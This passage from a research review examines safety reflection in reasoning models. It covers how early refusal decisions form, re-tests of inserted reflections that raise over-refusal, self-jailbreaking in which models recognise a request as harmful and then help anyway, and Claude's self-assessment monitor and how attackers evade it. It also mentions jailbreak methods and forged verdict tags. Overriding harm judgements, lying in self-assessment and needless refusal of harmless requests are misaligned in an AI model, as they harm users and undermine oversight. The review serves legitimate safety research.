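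The probe's yes-or-no predictions had a balanced accuracy of 76–88%, a measure that gives refusals and compliant answers equal weight. A similar classifier that saw only the first word of the trace did little better than chance, so the probe's accuracy did not come from a telling first word. A related measure showed the same early separation in five more models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The effect is therefore less likely to be limited to very small models, but much larger ones remain untested.

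Ri and colleagues accept that an early decision is not in itself a fault, since many requests are easy to judge. Predicting the decision successfully also does not prove that the model can no longer change course. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, provide causal evidence from a different setting, in which a model decides whether to call an outside tool. They could sometimes read the decision before the model had written any reasoning. When they altered the internal signal for that decision, behaviour flipped in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new choice.

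### Whether the rest of the trace matters

To find out how much the later thinking contributes, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces for each request, cut them at various points and sampled eight final answers from each shortened trace. If q is the share of those eight answers that refuse, their measure of disagreement is:

4q(1 − q)

This is 0 when all eight answers agree, about 0.44 when one differs, and 1 when they split evenly. With only the first 20% of the trace, the average was below 0.2 for every model, so all eight answers must have agreed for more than half of the shortened traces.

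The researchers conclude that the outcome rarely changes after that point. But their measure compares answers from the same shortened trace with one another, not with the answer after the full trace. A model that consistently complied at 20% of the trace and consistently refused at the end would score close to zero at both points.

In a more direct comparison, the researchers sampled 32 answers per request with thinking and 32 without. The majority outcome, refusal or compliance, was the same in both settings for 70–97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Thinking made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more and the other three models comply more, but it did not lead any model to both refuse fewer harmless requests and comply with fewer harmful ones. Forcing the models to continue past their natural stopping point changed little. Thinking can therefore change a substantial minority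 of outcomes, but it did not make these models better overall at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

A general instruction to reason does not seem to solve this problem either. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) added "Let's think step by step" to requests for models from four families, and this did not consistently reduce needless refusals. The content of the models' safety training mattered more. Models trained on explanations of why a request was harmful, without an explicit statement of refusal, answered many more harmless requests that looked harmful.

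Ri and colleagues also looked for switches between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance within a trace. They took four traces for each of 500 requests and had three commercial models label each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces, depending on the model, contained at least one switch. The researchers then sampled 100 final answers from the trace as it stood before the switch and 100 from the trace as it stood after.

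Suppose a model lists reasons to refuse and then writes that the user might be a novelist. If 97 of 100 answers are refusals before that passage and 95 are refusals after it, the apparent change of mind made no real difference. Between 71% and 92% of such switches had no statistically significant effect. Samples of this size can miss a shift from 50% to 60%, so some of these switches may have had modest effects. However, about three quarters of all switches came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed.

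The switches that had a significant effect moved the answers in the expected direction 87–98% of the time. The models can therefore deliberate about safety, but they seldom do. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 1,000 harmful WildJailbreak requests. The reasoning of four models usually stayed safe throughout, like a "rubber-stamp", and when it became harmful, it tended not to recover.

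Reflection in mathematics follows the same pattern. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer. Over 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged. The reflections used 17–48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Training on traces with more reflection raised accuracy by about four points, but nearly all of that gain came from better first answers. Training on reflection can therefore help even if reflection during generation does little. This may also explain why REFLECTOR's model kept most of its protection against one attack when the researchers blocked its reflection marker.

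### Re-testing the inserted reflections

Ri and colleagues then re-tested three methods that insert reflection without training: Progressive Self-Reflection, which prompts the model at intervals to check whether the text is harmful; SafeRemind, which inserts a reminder when the model becomes confident; and SafePath's opening phrase. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the over-refusal rate, both in per cent.

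| Model | No method | Progressive Self-Reflection | SafeRemind | SafePath phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 / 6.0 | 86.9 / 6.1 | 80.8 / 11.0 | 68.2 / 13.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 / 21.2 | 38.0 / 43.5 | 32.5 / 44.9 | 30.7 / 49.1 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 / 38.5 | 32.7 / 70.6 | 33.3 / 70.4 | 31.9 / 71.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 / 44.9 | 29.8 / 42.7 | 21.3 / 49.2 | 22.5 / 48.8 |

Every method that reduced attack success also increased over-refusal. Progressive Self-Reflection nearly halved attack success on Olmo but doubled over-refusal, and it barely changed either rate on Qwen.

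These methods can be compared with refusing at random. Cutting Olmo's attack success from 70.6% to 38.0% that way would require replacing 46% of its compliant answers with refusals. Doing the same on harmless requests would raise over-refusal to about 58%, compared with the 43.5% measured with Progressive Self-Reflection. SafePath's phrase on Qwen also did much better than random refusal, raising over-refusal to 13.5% instead of about 26%. On Phi, all three methods did worse than random refusal, pushing over-refusal above 70% when random refusals would have achieved the same safety gains with less than 60%.

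The results for Phi strongly support the sceptics. Olmo, and Qwen with SafePath's phrase, refused more but still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. This is compatible with Ri and colleagues' view that the methods only make models more cautious, since a more cautious model would refuse the most suspicious requests first.

The methods also reduced changes of mind. Olmo's traces averaged 1.43 such switches without any method and between 0.30 and 0.56 with one. The researchers take this as evidence that inserted reflections suppress deliberation. But a model that recognises a harmful request at once has no reason to switch, so fewer switches do not necessarily mean worse judgement.

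The re-test is stronger evidence about the original methods it followed more closely, and it changed Progressive Self-Reflection the most. Phan and colleagues designed that method to check the replies of models without a thinking trace, but the re-test checked only the trace. It also had the model write a short verdict and searched it for words such as "unsafe", instead of comparing the probabilities of "harmful" and "harmless".

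The re-test allowed at most four rounds of reflection per request. If a round is one check every 32 tokens, as in the original, the checks covered only the first 128 tokens of a trace that could run to 16,384. Stopping that early would make disguised requests much harder to catch. In Phan and colleagues' tests on Llama, CodeChameleon's encrypted requests succeeded 80.64% of the time with four checks and 60.52% when checks continued to the end. The re-test is therefore weak evidence about how well regular checks on a reply work.

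The re-test also used a different version of SafeRemind. Kim and colleagues insert one reminder when entropy falls below a fixed threshold at the end of a line. The re-test inserted up to three, each when entropy fell more than 1.5 standard deviations below its average over the previous ten tokens. Kim and colleagues found that extra reminders tend to increase refusals, but the re-test's reminder was milder. It was a question about whether the request involved potentially harmful content, with no list of forbidden categories or instruction not to respond.

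SafePath uses the same phrase in the same position as the version that Jeung and colleagues tested without training. Its results are the fairest evidence in the table, and over-refusal rose on all four models.

### Defences that require training

The trade-off also held for six trained defences. ThinkSafe, which fine-tunes a model on its own safety reasoning, cut Qwen's attack success from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 44.6%. Training GPT-OSS-20B on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety-reasoning examples, cut over-refusal from 44.9% to 14.8% but raised attack success from 26.5% to 71.7%, perhaps because the new examples overwrote some of the model's earlier safety training. None of the nine methods tested improved both rates on any of the four models.

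Ri and colleagues did not test models that had learned a dedicated marker, such as the reset token, the red flag token or REFLECTOR's reflection tokens. They also did not test Self-ReSET, which trains a model to recover from its own unsafe reasoning and barely changed over-refusal on XSTest. Those methods could do better, but XSTest is much easier than the harmless requests in the re-test. Training with rewards does not guarantee success either, since RAPO, one of the six defences, uses rewards that cover both harmful and harmless requests, and over-refusal still rose on all four models.

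*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested Reasoning-to-Defend, Zhu and colleagues' method for training explicit safety labels. It reports that the method reliably refused harmful requests but often refused many more ordinary Alpaca instructions too. The paper's own method takes it as given that the safety decision comes early, and tries to improve that decision by training the model to make it before the thinking trace begins. This achieved a better balance, although some needless refusals remained.

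### Recognising harm and helping anyway

A reflection can also fail after the model correctly recognises that a request is harmful. In self-jailbreaking, the model then argues itself into helping. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) describe a request for a plan to steal credit card details from a shop's customers. The model notes that this is a serious crime, suggests that the user may be a security professional testing defences, and then provides the plan.

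Yong and Bach found this behaviour in models that had trained on mathematics, science or code, without any harmful examples. Before that training, the models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT. Afterwards they complied with 60–95%, and self-jailbreaking accounted for roughly 20–60% of those failures. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the trace had correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. The researchers also asked three of the models directly whether the requests were safe, and the models answered correctly 95–99% of the time.

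The researchers examined one model's internals and found that its signal for compliance was much stronger than in the version without reasoning training, even at the last token of the request, before any thinking. This fits Ri and colleagues' finding that the outcome is predictable from the start. But a self-jailbreaking sentence in the reasoning also strengthened the signal for compliance and weakened the signal for harmfulness, while an alternative sentence at the same point changed neither by much.

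Mao and colleagues found an even higher share of such failures on 2,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak. For DeepSeek-R1, 93.7% of unsafe answers came after the model had identified the risk and then overridden that judgement. In 57% of these cases it treated adding a warning as enough, and in 41% it assumed the user had an innocent purpose.

A marker that only prompts the model to identify harm would not prevent these failures. Designs in which software stops generation based on the verdict have an advantage, because the model cannot then generate reasons to override it.

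A late reflection can also work if the model has been trained to follow it. Mao and colleagues added a self-check to the end of flawed thinking traces and trained models on the check and the answer that followed, but not on the flawed reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, average attack success fell from 41.7% to 11.5%, while average accuracy in mathematics, science and coding hardly changed (81.3% to 80.8%). But the main comparison did not include harmless requests that look harmful, so it provides little evidence about over-refusal.

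Yong and Bach raised refusals of harmful requests above 95% by mixing only 50 examples of safety reasoning into the ordinary training data. In about 37% of the safe replies, the trace still contained self-jailbreaking (excuses for complying), but the model did not act on it.

### Hesitation in the training data

Examples of safety reasoning can teach a model to waver. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned smaller models on safe responses from DeepSeek-R1. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the PAIR attack's success rate only from 66% to 54%.

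The researchers traced much of the problem to what they call weak vacillation, in which the reasoning firmly rejects the harmful request but hesitates over the harmless-looking framing around it, such as whether to play the character the user asked for. A guard model had approved these examples because they contained nothing harmful. Removing every other risky pattern did not improve safety, but also removing weak vacillation cut attack success from 45% to 21%.

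They then asked DeepSeek-R1 for new examples in which the model refuses a harmful request immediately, without considering other ways to fulfil it. Averaged over four models, PAIR attacks succeeded 13% of the time after training on these examples, compared with 63% after training on the original ones. Refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from about 2% to 7.5%. Some increase is unsurprising, since considering innocent explanations can lead a model to help a thief, but it also lets the model help a shop owner who asks the same question.

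Short reasoning from GPT-4o worked about as well as these longer examples, which supports the sceptics' view that long deliberation adds little to safety. But reasoning still mattered for some models. Training on a fixed refusal with an empty thinking trace worked very well for Qwen3-14B, but left average attack success between 27% and 63% on the three DeepSeek-distilled models.

### Changing the first token

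If the outcome depends so heavily on the start of the trace, changing a single token there should have a large effect. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on DeepSeek-distilled reasoning models, comparing an internal signal associated with refusal in these models and in ordinary chat models from the same families. The signal was fairly similar in both groups while they read a harmful request. At the first generated token, it dropped sharply in the reasoning models but stayed strong in the chat models. The reasoning models nearly always began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when they later refused.

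Forcing the reasoning trace to begin with a single safety-related token, such as "Safety", cut attack success on StrongREJECT from 49.2% to 20.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.4% to 4.5% for an 8-billion-parameter model. SafePath's full phrase was slightly less effective, with attack success at 24.6% and 10.5%. One word can hardly start a careful examination of the request, so much of the phrase's benefit probably comes from replacing the model's usual agreeable opening.

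Yang and colleagues then trained an artificial token to insert at this position, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The table shows attack success on StrongREJECT and then refusals of XSTest's harmless questions, both in per cent.

| Method | DeepSeek-distilled Llama-8B | DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 / 5.2 | 49.2 / 13.2 | 5.8 / 1.6 |
| SafePath phrase, inserted | 10.5 / 22.4 | 24.6 / 38.0 | 0.3 / 6.0 |
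| SafePath, fine-tuned | 2.6 / 74.8 | 6.4 / 54.8 | 1.9 / 9.2 |
| Trained token | 2.2 / 11.6 | 4.8 / 37.2 | 0.0 / 11.2 |

Over-refusal rose in every case, as the sceptics would expect, but by very different amounts. On the Llama model, fine-tuned SafePath and the trained token were about equally safe on StrongREJECT, yet the fine-tuned version refused three quarters of the harmless questions and the token version about one in nine. The trained token was less effective against disguised requests, with 23.2% of WildJailbreak attacks still succeeding on Llama. Yang and colleagues suggest that such attacks work earlier, by changing how the model judges the request while reading it.

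## Can a model recognise harm in its own output in time?

Every trigger that relies on the model's own judgement assumes that the model can tell when its text has become harmful. A model that judges a text correctly when asked may still never flag harm unprompted, or may flag it only after writing the harmful part. The evidence is strongest for judging on request and weakens as the model has to act sooner and with less help.

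### Judging a conversation when asked

Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked Claude to judge its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how software adds a short instruction after each reply, asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

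At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so harm that neither flagged doesn't count as a miss.

Self-assessment adds little computation because it reuses work the model has already done. As a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for the next one. At the end of a reply, the cache already covers the whole conversation, so the model only has to process the self-assessment instruction and write a few more tokens, whereas a separate guard model has to read everything from the start. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the added computation at under 2%, compared with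 nearly a quarter for some separate safety models.

According to the same report, Claude first learned to imitate example assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic computed the loss only on the assessments, so Claude did not learn to write the harmful conversations. Anthropic then rewarded it for accurate verdicts. Of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%, both at a 1% false-positive rate. When Anthropic removed all the training examples of financial fraud, the model still caught more than 80% of it. Both results support Xhonneux and colleagues' argument that a safeguard inside a model improves as the model does.

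But self-assessment runs after the reply, when the user may already have the harmful answer. It judges the complete exchange, so it has more information than a check in the middle of a sentence. The delay of a few seconds does not matter when Anthropic searches the collected verdicts each night for accounts with repeated serious flags. Anthropic found more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse from a single customer this way.

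### When the judge took part in the conversation

A user who has persuaded Claude to help may also have persuaded it to judge its answer harmless. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, calls this a circular dependency. A small moderation model understands less, but it did not write the answer and was not the target of the user's persuasion.

The 78% figure does not answer this question, because it can include refusals, in which nobody had talked Claude into anything. A conversation counts as potentially harmful based on the request alone. A test of live blocking is more informative. According to 凤凰网, using the verdicts to block attacks would have lowered the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, so about two thirds of the otherwise successful attacks would still have worked. The reported explanation is that attackers who see a block learn which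 wording caused it and try another. A reflection marker that visibly changes the reply gives them the same information.

Anthropic hides the verdicts from attackers and uses them as one of several layers of defence. Hiding them prevents trial and error, but it doesn't make the verdict independent. 凤凰网 lists two further limits: Claude inherits the blind spots of the model that taught it, and a future model that deceived people in its answers could also lie in its assessments.

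An experiment on AI agents tested what happens when the check is separated from the conversation. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, planted false facts, preferences, instructions or personas in the agents' context, and measured how often the planted content showed up in their answers. The effect of a defence is:

reduction = 1 − (rate with the defence) / (rate without it)

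When a model reflected within the contaminated context, the best result was a 45% reduction in how often planted content appeared in its answers. A reduction of that size would, for example, lower the rate from 80% of answers to 44%. GPT-4o-mini showed no reduction, and Claude Sonnet 4 included planted content 14% more often. When the check ran in a separate context, the reduction ranged from 20% to 79%, with a median of 36.5%.

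Some of these differences may be due to chance, since Wang ran only 20 to 100 trials per model. Most of the planted material was also not dangerous. A model has little reason to suspect a preferred date format, but instructions for a burglary might stand out even in a contaminated context. Still, the results favour running the check in a fresh context. So do those of Yong and Bach, whose models recognised harmful requests when asked directly but still fulfilled many of them after generating justifications for doing so.

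With a fresh context, the model has to process the text again instead of reusing the KV cache. If the program leaves out earlier turns, the check may also miss that the person asking about blind spots owns the shop. A fresh context helps less when the deception is in the request itself, because the check needs the request to judge the reply.

### Reasoning before the verdict

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model judges better if it reasons first, by running the same classifiers with and without written reasoning. In both cases, they scored each text by the probability that the classifier's next word would be "Unsafe", much as Phan and colleagues do in Progressive Self-Reflection. They measured recall, the share of unsafe texts caught, with the threshold set so that at most 1% of safe texts raised an alarm. The results below are for safety classification.

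| Classifier | Accuracy, with reasoning / without | Recall at 1% false positives, with reasoning / without |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned for safety | 80.6% / 76.9% | 13.8% / 40.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.6% / 80.4% | 8.1% / 31.7% |
| K2-Think | 82.4% / 81.7% | 16.1% / 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-32B | 80.2% / 81.9% | 22.3% / 39.9% |

Reasoning made the fine-tuned model more accurate on average but hardly helped the other three. (The gains were larger in a second task, detecting answers that a source document does not support.) When false alarms had to be rare, reasoning lowered recall by nearly half or more for all four models.

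The cause seems to be overconfidence. Without reasoning, many of the classifiers' mistakes had middling scores, so a strict threshold could exclude them. With reasoning, almost every score was close to 0 or 1, including the wrong ones. In one example, a user asked for a short video script about making money with AI tools. The probability of "Unsafe" rose from 9% at the start of the reasoning to 99% at the end, as the model brought up vulnerable people, scams and get-rich-quick schemes. A reflection on the shop owner's question could go wrong in the same way, since every sentence about what thieves look for makes further suspicion more likely.

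Chegini and colleagues also asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number. At a 1% false positive rate and without reasoning, the stated numbers caught 10.0% of unsafe texts, while the word probabilities caught 30.6%. In the document task, averaging QwQ's scores with and without reasoning gave a recall of 58.0%, compared with 51.8% without reasoning and 39.2% with it.

These models are smaller and older than Claude Fable 5, and the test sets differ, so the table does not contradict Anthropic's 78%. The comparison between the two modes matters more for designing a marker. A check that runs many times in each reply should read a probability directly, as Progressive Self-Reflection and the red flag token do. Written reflection is more useful after the alarm, when it can guide a rewrite, as in CARE.

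### Noticing an error while writing

In all of these tests, the model is told when to judge. A model that triggers its own marker has to notice the problem while it is still generating, and a study of models solving maths problems suggests that this is much harder. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ* (Theron, 2026) tested four open-weight models with 7 to 15 billion parameters on problems they solved step by step. After each step, the models had to rate, as percentages, their confidence in that step and their confidence that everything so far was correct. This is easier than flagging a problem unprompted, because the format requires a rating after every step.

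Each model attempted each problem eight times, and Theron kept the problems that the model solved only some of the time, so that its errors were avoidable. Claude Opus 5.5, which could see the correct solution but not the percentages, located the first wrong step in each failed attempt. In a blind check of 30 attempts, it agreed with Theron's judgement on 28.

The models' confidence ratings barely changed at the 2,017 errors. At the first wrong step, the models' average confidence that they were still on track was between 95.1% and 99.9%. It fell by at least ten points at 8.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors. Even Llama's drops were weak evidence of an error, because they also occurred at 4.1% of comparable correct steps. When Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution, the ratings distinguished wrong steps from correct ones with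 an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.561, where 0.5 is guessing.

In the second half of the experiment, the program cut off a solution after the first wrong step, inserted confidence ratings of either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. With the low rating, the models backtracked more often, meaning that they reconsidered earlier steps in words without deleting anything. The share of continuations with backtracking rose from 3.8% to 12.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 17.3% to 33.9% for Llama, from 4.5% to 10.9% for Mistral-7B and from 20.5% to 44.5% for Phi-4. All four models also reached the right answer more often.

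The effect was larger when the prompt told the models to re-examine their work whenever the second rating fell below 50%. The next table gives the results under that rule, including a control in which the program inserted the same low rating after a correct step. The last two columns show how often the final answer was right when the rating was 95% and when it was 10%.

| Model | Backtracks after a wrong step | Backtracks after a correct step | Right answers, wrong step | Right answers, correct step |
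|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7% | 42.0% | 23.0% → 38.0% | 89.8% → 84.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.3% | 91.7% | 16.6% → 32.5% | 76.2% → 53.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 29.5% | 23.7% | 6.9% → 9.4% | 69.3% → 58.3% |
| Phi-4 | 83.5% | 83.5% | 3.5% → 38.5% | 90.3% → 81.2% |

The models backtracked almost as often when nothing was wrong. They responded to the inserted number and hardly at all to the quality of the step before it, so the outside signal has to be right often enough to justify the damage. If a share π of the alarms is correct, a correct alarm raises accuracy by G and a false one lowers it by L, then the alarms help on average when:

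π × G > (1 − π) × L, or π > L / (G + L)

For Llama, G is 15.9 points and L is 22.8, so at least 59% of the alarms must be correct. The threshold is 81% for Mistral, 28% for Qwen and 21% for Phi-4, although Phi-4's figure is uncertain because it rests on only 18 correct solutions. False alarms also accumulate over a long answer. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, a solution whose first error comes at the sixth step has a 77% chance of reaching that step without a false alarm.

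It is uncertain how far these results apply to safety. A model may lack the knowledge needed to detect its own mistake in algebra, but one that writes burglary advice usually has the concept of burglary. The models also had not been trained to rate their steps and had to express doubt as a number, which worked badly in Chegini and colleagues' tests too. Theron did not test whether the token probabilities contained a better signal, or whether the same models could find the errors when shown their solutions afresh. Larger models and models trained to reason may also do better.

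The safety experiments show a similar gap, however, and training narrows it. Llama-3-8B almost never wrote the reset token until preference training taught it to. Li and colleagues' model caught 91% of unsafe responses, and 95% of its alarms were correct, but it gave its verdicts at a fixed point after each segment. For a model without such training, it makes more sense to have a schedule, a guard model or an internal probe trigger the interruption, and to rely on the model's own ability for the response.

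### Noticing before the harmful part

The earliest useful time for an alarm is before the model writes anything. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) shows how a probe of the model's internal representations can fail at the last token of the request, even though the model has processed the whole request by then. The study covers only the model's processing of the request, not the text it generates.

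Doda used probes trained on plain harmful and harmless requests to three models. At the last token, the probes caught about 95% of new harmful requests, but between 64% and 87% when jailbreak templates surrounded the same requests with role-play or other framing. Larger probes did not reliably do better.

Doda then ran the probes over every earlier token. In 279 of the missed prompts, Doda could locate the original harmful request inside the template, and in all 279 the probe gave a high score at that request and a low one by the end. But the highest score anywhere in the prompt was useless as an alarm, because it also flagged every harmless question in XSTest. For Llama, harmless questions averaged 0.998 at their highest point and 0.229 at the last token. The high scores in the 279 prompts are therefore only weak evidence that the probe detected the harm midway and lost it by the last token.

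Better evidence comes from the pattern over the whole request. Doda fitted two statistical models to sequences of internal representations z, one to harmful requests and one to harmless ones, and scored each new request of T tokens by which model explained it better:

score = [ log p(z | harmful) − log p(z | harmless) ] / T

This caught more disguised requests and raised fewer false alarms, although neither the fitting nor the threshold used any jailbreaks.

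| Model | Disguised requests caught, last token → whole request | Harmless XSTest questions flagged, last token → whole request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% → 98.1% | 23.0% → 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% → 97.0% | 32.5% → 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% → 97.0% | 36.0% → 6.0% |

Doda presents the method as a diagnosis rather than a finished detector, and did not test it against attackers who know about it. A false-alarm rate of 6–15% on questions that merely sound dangerous would also be too high for a hard stop. But the comparison suggests that a trigger should combine evidence over a stretch of text rather than rely on one position or on the highest of many readings. Shen and colleagues' running total does this for the disagreement between two models.

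Commercial developers already use internal signals of this kind. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes patterns in Claude's internal activations that indicate a harmful request before Claude has formulated a response. An early signal of harm differs from a decision to refuse, though. Ri and colleagues' first-token probe predicted the model's behaviour, which was often to comply with a harmful request. A trigger that reads the harm signal directly can intervene even when the model would comply.

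Some harm appears only as the reply develops, so monitoring has to continue throughout the reply. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe that reads a large model's activations at every token and carries information forward from one token to the next. They trained it on more than a million labelled chunks of agents' work. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in the calibration data, it caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used another model, Kimi K3, to read the text. Running the probe on an extra GPU reduced the system's output speed by 0.6%.

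This is much faster than a written reflection, but the probe was trained only on cyber misuse, and 凤凰网 describes conventional probes as limited to the categories their developers defined in advance. Claude's self-assessment recognised kinds of misuse missing from its training, but it came only after the reply. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, though part of a chunk may already have been generated when the alarm comes. A provider that wants to stop the text before the user sees it therefore still needs to hold some of it back, as CARE does with its buffer.

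## Does the form or wording of the marker matter?

Researchers have used four forms of marker to start a safety check: a single new special token, a special token followed by a written explanation, a fixed verdict of one or two words, and an ordinary phrase such as "wait" or "let me check". The form affects what a provider's software can do with the marker, but its effect on safety is less certain because most studies test only one form.

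### What the model already knows about a marker

A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each entry in its vocabulary and uses it to interpret that token wherever it appears. It uses a similar list to score the token as a possible next word. Pretraining tunes both lists for ordinary words on a vast amount of text. A new special token, added as a single vocabulary entry, starts with random or arbitrary numbers, so it means nothing until the model learns when to write it and what to write next. Naming the token "reflect" doesn't connect it to the English word unless a developer copies the word's numbers across.

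REFLECTOR uses special tokens to introduce written explanations. Ma and colleagues found that the original Llama model didn't write these tokens by itself, so when they skipped fine-tuning, they had to add instructions to every request listing the tokens, what should follow each one and the order in which to use them.

An ordinary phrase carries associations from pretraining. People often write "wait" just before they correct themselves, so inserting the word makes a correction more likely without further training. SafePath's opening phrase and the apology that CARE inserts both rely on such associations. But a developer can't choose which associations a phrase carries. An apology implies that something has gone wrong, even when the guard model has raised a false alarm.

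A fixed verdict falls in between. "Safe" and "unsafe" already have everyday meanings, so the model mainly has to learn where to put the verdict and what the developer counts as unsafe. Consistent placement seems to matter. Li and colleagues point out that the developers of SafeLM put safety tags at random positions in unsafe pretraining documents, so a tag could come before the harmful passage. SafeLM's tags work much less well without a special decoding procedure, while verdicts that always come right after the relevant passage work with ordinary decoding. The two models differ in many other ways, including the amount of training text, so the comparison is only suggestive.

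### Reading and adjusting the probability

A single token is the easiest form to control. The model gives each candidate token a score, and decoding converts the scores into probabilities. If a provider subtracts b from the score of a marker with probability p, the new probability p′ satisfies:

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(−b) × p / (1 − p)

With b = 5, a marker with a probability of 50% falls to 0.7%, but one at 99.9% falls only to 87%. The adjustment nearly eliminates alarms with middling probabilities and keeps most of those that were almost certain. This may be why subtracting 5 from the reset token's score removed most of the delay with little loss of safety. The red flag token goes further because software reads its probability directly, so the token never has to appear in the text.

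The probability of a phrase is a product:

p(let me check) = p(let) × p(me | let) × p(check | let me)

If these three factors are 0.02, 0.5 and 0.1, the phrase has a probability of 0.001. A check is more likely than that, because the model could also write "hold on" or "is this right?" Lowering the score of "let" would also interfere with harmless text such as "let x be the price".

A program can easily read a verdict because its position and the words to compare are known. Phan and colleagues compare "harmless" with "harmful" and allow for verdict words that take up several tokens. This matters if a vocabulary splits both words after "harm", because the first token would then be the same for both verdicts.

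### What the user sees

Software can remove a special token before the user sees it, but the provider has to handle the text around the token too. In one of REFLECTOR's training examples, the reply begins with the first step of a cyberattack. The model then takes about 40 words to call its plan unethical and propose security audits instead, before it refuses. A provider would have to hide the explanation and delete the harmful opening, which the marker leaves in place.

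Li and colleagues' verdicts sit between thinking tags, so software can hide them too, although a long answer contains many of them. An ordinary phrase used as a marker is harmless inside a hidden thinking trace, but in a visible answer it might make a shop owner who asks about blind spots wonder why the assistant has stopped to check itself.

### Blocking REFLECTOR's token

Ma and colleagues tested whether REFLECTOR needs its marker by setting the reflect token's score to minus infinity at every step, so the model could never write it. This imitates an attacker who controls decoding.

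| Test | Token allowed | Token blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Defence against the DRA attack | 92.31% | 90.76% |
| Defence on toxic WildChat requests | 81.20% | 80.00% |
| Accuracy on AdvGLUE, a language test | 68.29% | 67.04% |

On the 520 DRA requests, the difference is eight replies, which could easily be chance. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model has internalised the correction and doesn't depend on a surface cue. Their results partly support this. The original model resisted DRA only 10% of the time, so training produced a large change that persists without the token. The model had also learned to reflect regularly, since reflection preceded most successful defences in a separate test.

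But the same numbers fit a simpler explanation, in which the token has little effect and the model has mainly learned to refuse. A harmless final answer earned 1.0 points without a reflection and 1.3 with one, so the model could get most of the reward by refusing at once. DRA requests are also easy to recognise, and the fine-tuning data contained many of them.

The text the model wrote with the token blocked would help to decide between these explanations, but Ma and colleagues report only the scores. The model may have criticised its plan in plain words, gone straight to the explore token, which the researchers didn't block, and proposed a safe alternative there, or refused from the start. The test therefore shows that the model doesn't need the token, but not that it still reflects.

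The token may still have been useful during training. The judge used the markers to separate the first attempt from the final response, and the bonus for reflecting required a way to detect reflection.

Blocking the tokens did much more damage in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, where attack success on plain requests rose from 1% to 18%. In that design, software deletes a harmful passage when the tokens appear, so without them the passage stays in the reply. REFLECTOR's token doesn't trigger any such action. A marker is probably harder to replace when a program acts on it than when it only introduces more text.

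### Whether the answer follows the verdict

A verdict can strongly influence what the model writes next. In Li and colleagues' artificial medical world, the researchers started replies to harmful questions either with a forged "Safe" tag or with the neutral word "The". These are the shares of questions that the models then answered:

| Where the model learned verdicts | Question | Forged "Safe" tag | "The" |
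|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training only | One step of cause and effect | 44.20% | 25.60% |
| Post-training only | Two steps | 64.20% | 2.20% |
| Pretraining and post-training | One step | 7.60% | 3.60% |
| Pretraining and post-training | Two steps | 16.80% | 0.40% |

The forged tag probably works because it fills the place at the start of a reply where the model normally puts its own verdict on the request. The effect was largest in models that had learned verdicts only in post-training. A provider can reserve a special token and strip it from anything users submit, but it can't ban an ordinary word like "safe", so it has to protect the tags around such a verdict or the position where it appears.

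A model can also write a correct verdict and then fail to act on it. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) trained versions of Llama-3-8B to reflect between special tags and give a safety score. Reflection lowered attack success overall, but in one published example the model reflected accurately, gave the lowest possible score of 0.0 and then answered the harmful request. The researchers reduced this problem by requiring the final response to refer explicitly to the score, in wording such as "I find the smallest safety degree". Li and colleagues avoid it by training the model to end the text immediately after an "Unsafe" verdict.

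### Adding a hint to the verdict

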